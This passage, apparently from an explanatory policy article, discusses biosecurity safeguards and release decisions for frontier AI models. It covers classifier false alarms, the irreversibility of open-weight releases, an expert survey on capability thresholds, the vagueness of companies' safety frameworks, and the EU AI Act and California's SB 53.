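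Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on Fable 5.1. If so, many of the earlier blocks came from imprecise classifiers rather than from the decision to be cautious. In the formula above, more precise classifiers lower F, which makes safeguards worthwhile at a lower probability of danger. Blocked users usually get a worse answer rather than none, because a less capable model responds instead. But a virologist working on a vaccine could still lose help with the most important part of the work.

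### When a release can't be reversed

A company that runs its model on its own servers can loosen safeguards that prove unnecessary, or tighten them if new evidence appears. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers who release a model to a limited group with precautionary safeguards while they continue testing. It warns that this approach mainly helps with risks that grow gradually, because a sudden catastrophe could happen before anyone reacts.

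None of these measures work for open-weight models, because users can retrain the model and the developer can't recall it. The Forum also suggests treating a test result as valid for a limited time, since people may find better ways to use a model months after its release. If a later test shows that an open-weight model is riskier than first thought, the developer can do little about it.

Developers therefore need to test an open model after modifying it as an attacker might. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and concluded that even this version didn't reach the company's High threshold. Reflection AI's small trial instead compared Beam with an existing open model.

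A false alarm does more harm for an open model than for a closed one, because it may mean withholding the whole model from everyone rather than blocking some harmless requests. If a miss and a false alarm both become ten times as harmful, the cut-off in the formula stays at 5%. The case for demanding stronger evidence of safety for an open model is that a miss would be permanent and could involve a weapon capable of killing millions, which probably makes it much more than ten times as harmful. Delaying the release can also be a compromise, because it gives the developer time to run a laboratory trial and release the model later if the results are good.

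### How experts would set thresholds

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts who should make these decisions and on what evidence. The researchers, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and Oxford, invited 379 people in autumn 2024, and 166 took part. Respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

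| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay below thresholds | 1.44 |
| Accredited third parties should check whether a model exceeds a threshold | 1.28 |
| Limits of current evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and apply | 1.21 |
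| Panels of different stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Threat models should inform capability thresholds | 1.05 |
| Human uplift studies should inform capability thresholds | 0.61 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The respondents rejected something close to current practice, in which each company writes its own thresholds and decides whether its model has crossed them. They were less clear about how binding a threshold should be. On average they agreed (0.83) that a company should pause if a model crosses a capability threshold and adequate safeguards aren't available, but they were neutral (0.00) on whether unreliable risk estimates are a reason not to use risk thresholds as strict rules. These answers leave a lot of room for the kind of judgement that Anthropic used for CB-2.

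They preferred threat models to uplift studies as a basis for thresholds, even though uplift studies provide more direct evidence. In 2024 the published uplift studies were small, and a threat model is needed anyway to decide what a study should test.

Private-sector respondents tended to disagree that open models need separate thresholds (−0.42), while everyone else tended to agree (0.52). The private-sector averages that Schuett and colleagues report for these comparisons are all multiples of one twelfth, which suggests they may come from as few as 12 people. Most of those invited to take the survey belonged to an OECD network of AI policy experts, so few are likely to have been weapons specialists. The survey also did not include a direct question about whether thresholds are a good idea.

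### What outsiders can check and what the law requires

Outsiders can read a developer's framework, the scores it chooses to publish and its explanation of the decision, but they usually can't see the marking rubrics or learn which results would have changed the decision.

The frameworks are often too vague to hold a company to. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. A company that adopted the best practice from every framework would score 54%, which means that much of the shortfall has causes other than the difficulty of the science. Many frameworks say only that the company "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, so it can skip those steps without breaking its commitments.

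This matters more now that laws refer to the frameworks. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU AI Office a framework that meets specified risk-management criteria. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks, which must also cover models used inside the company. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

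Neither law names a biology test that developers must run or a score at which they must act, so developers still choose the evidence and make the judgement. SB 53 may encourage vague promises, because a precise commitment is easier to violate. The EU partly avoids this problem by setting criteria for what a framework must contain.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for stricter legislation on 30 November 2026. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei wants government agencies or licensed third parties to run mandatory tests, and regulators to have the power to block a model's release or internal use. He also wants independent evaluators to work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could see the private rubrics and ask in advance what feasibility score would put a model over CB-2, without publishing anything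 that would help an attacker.
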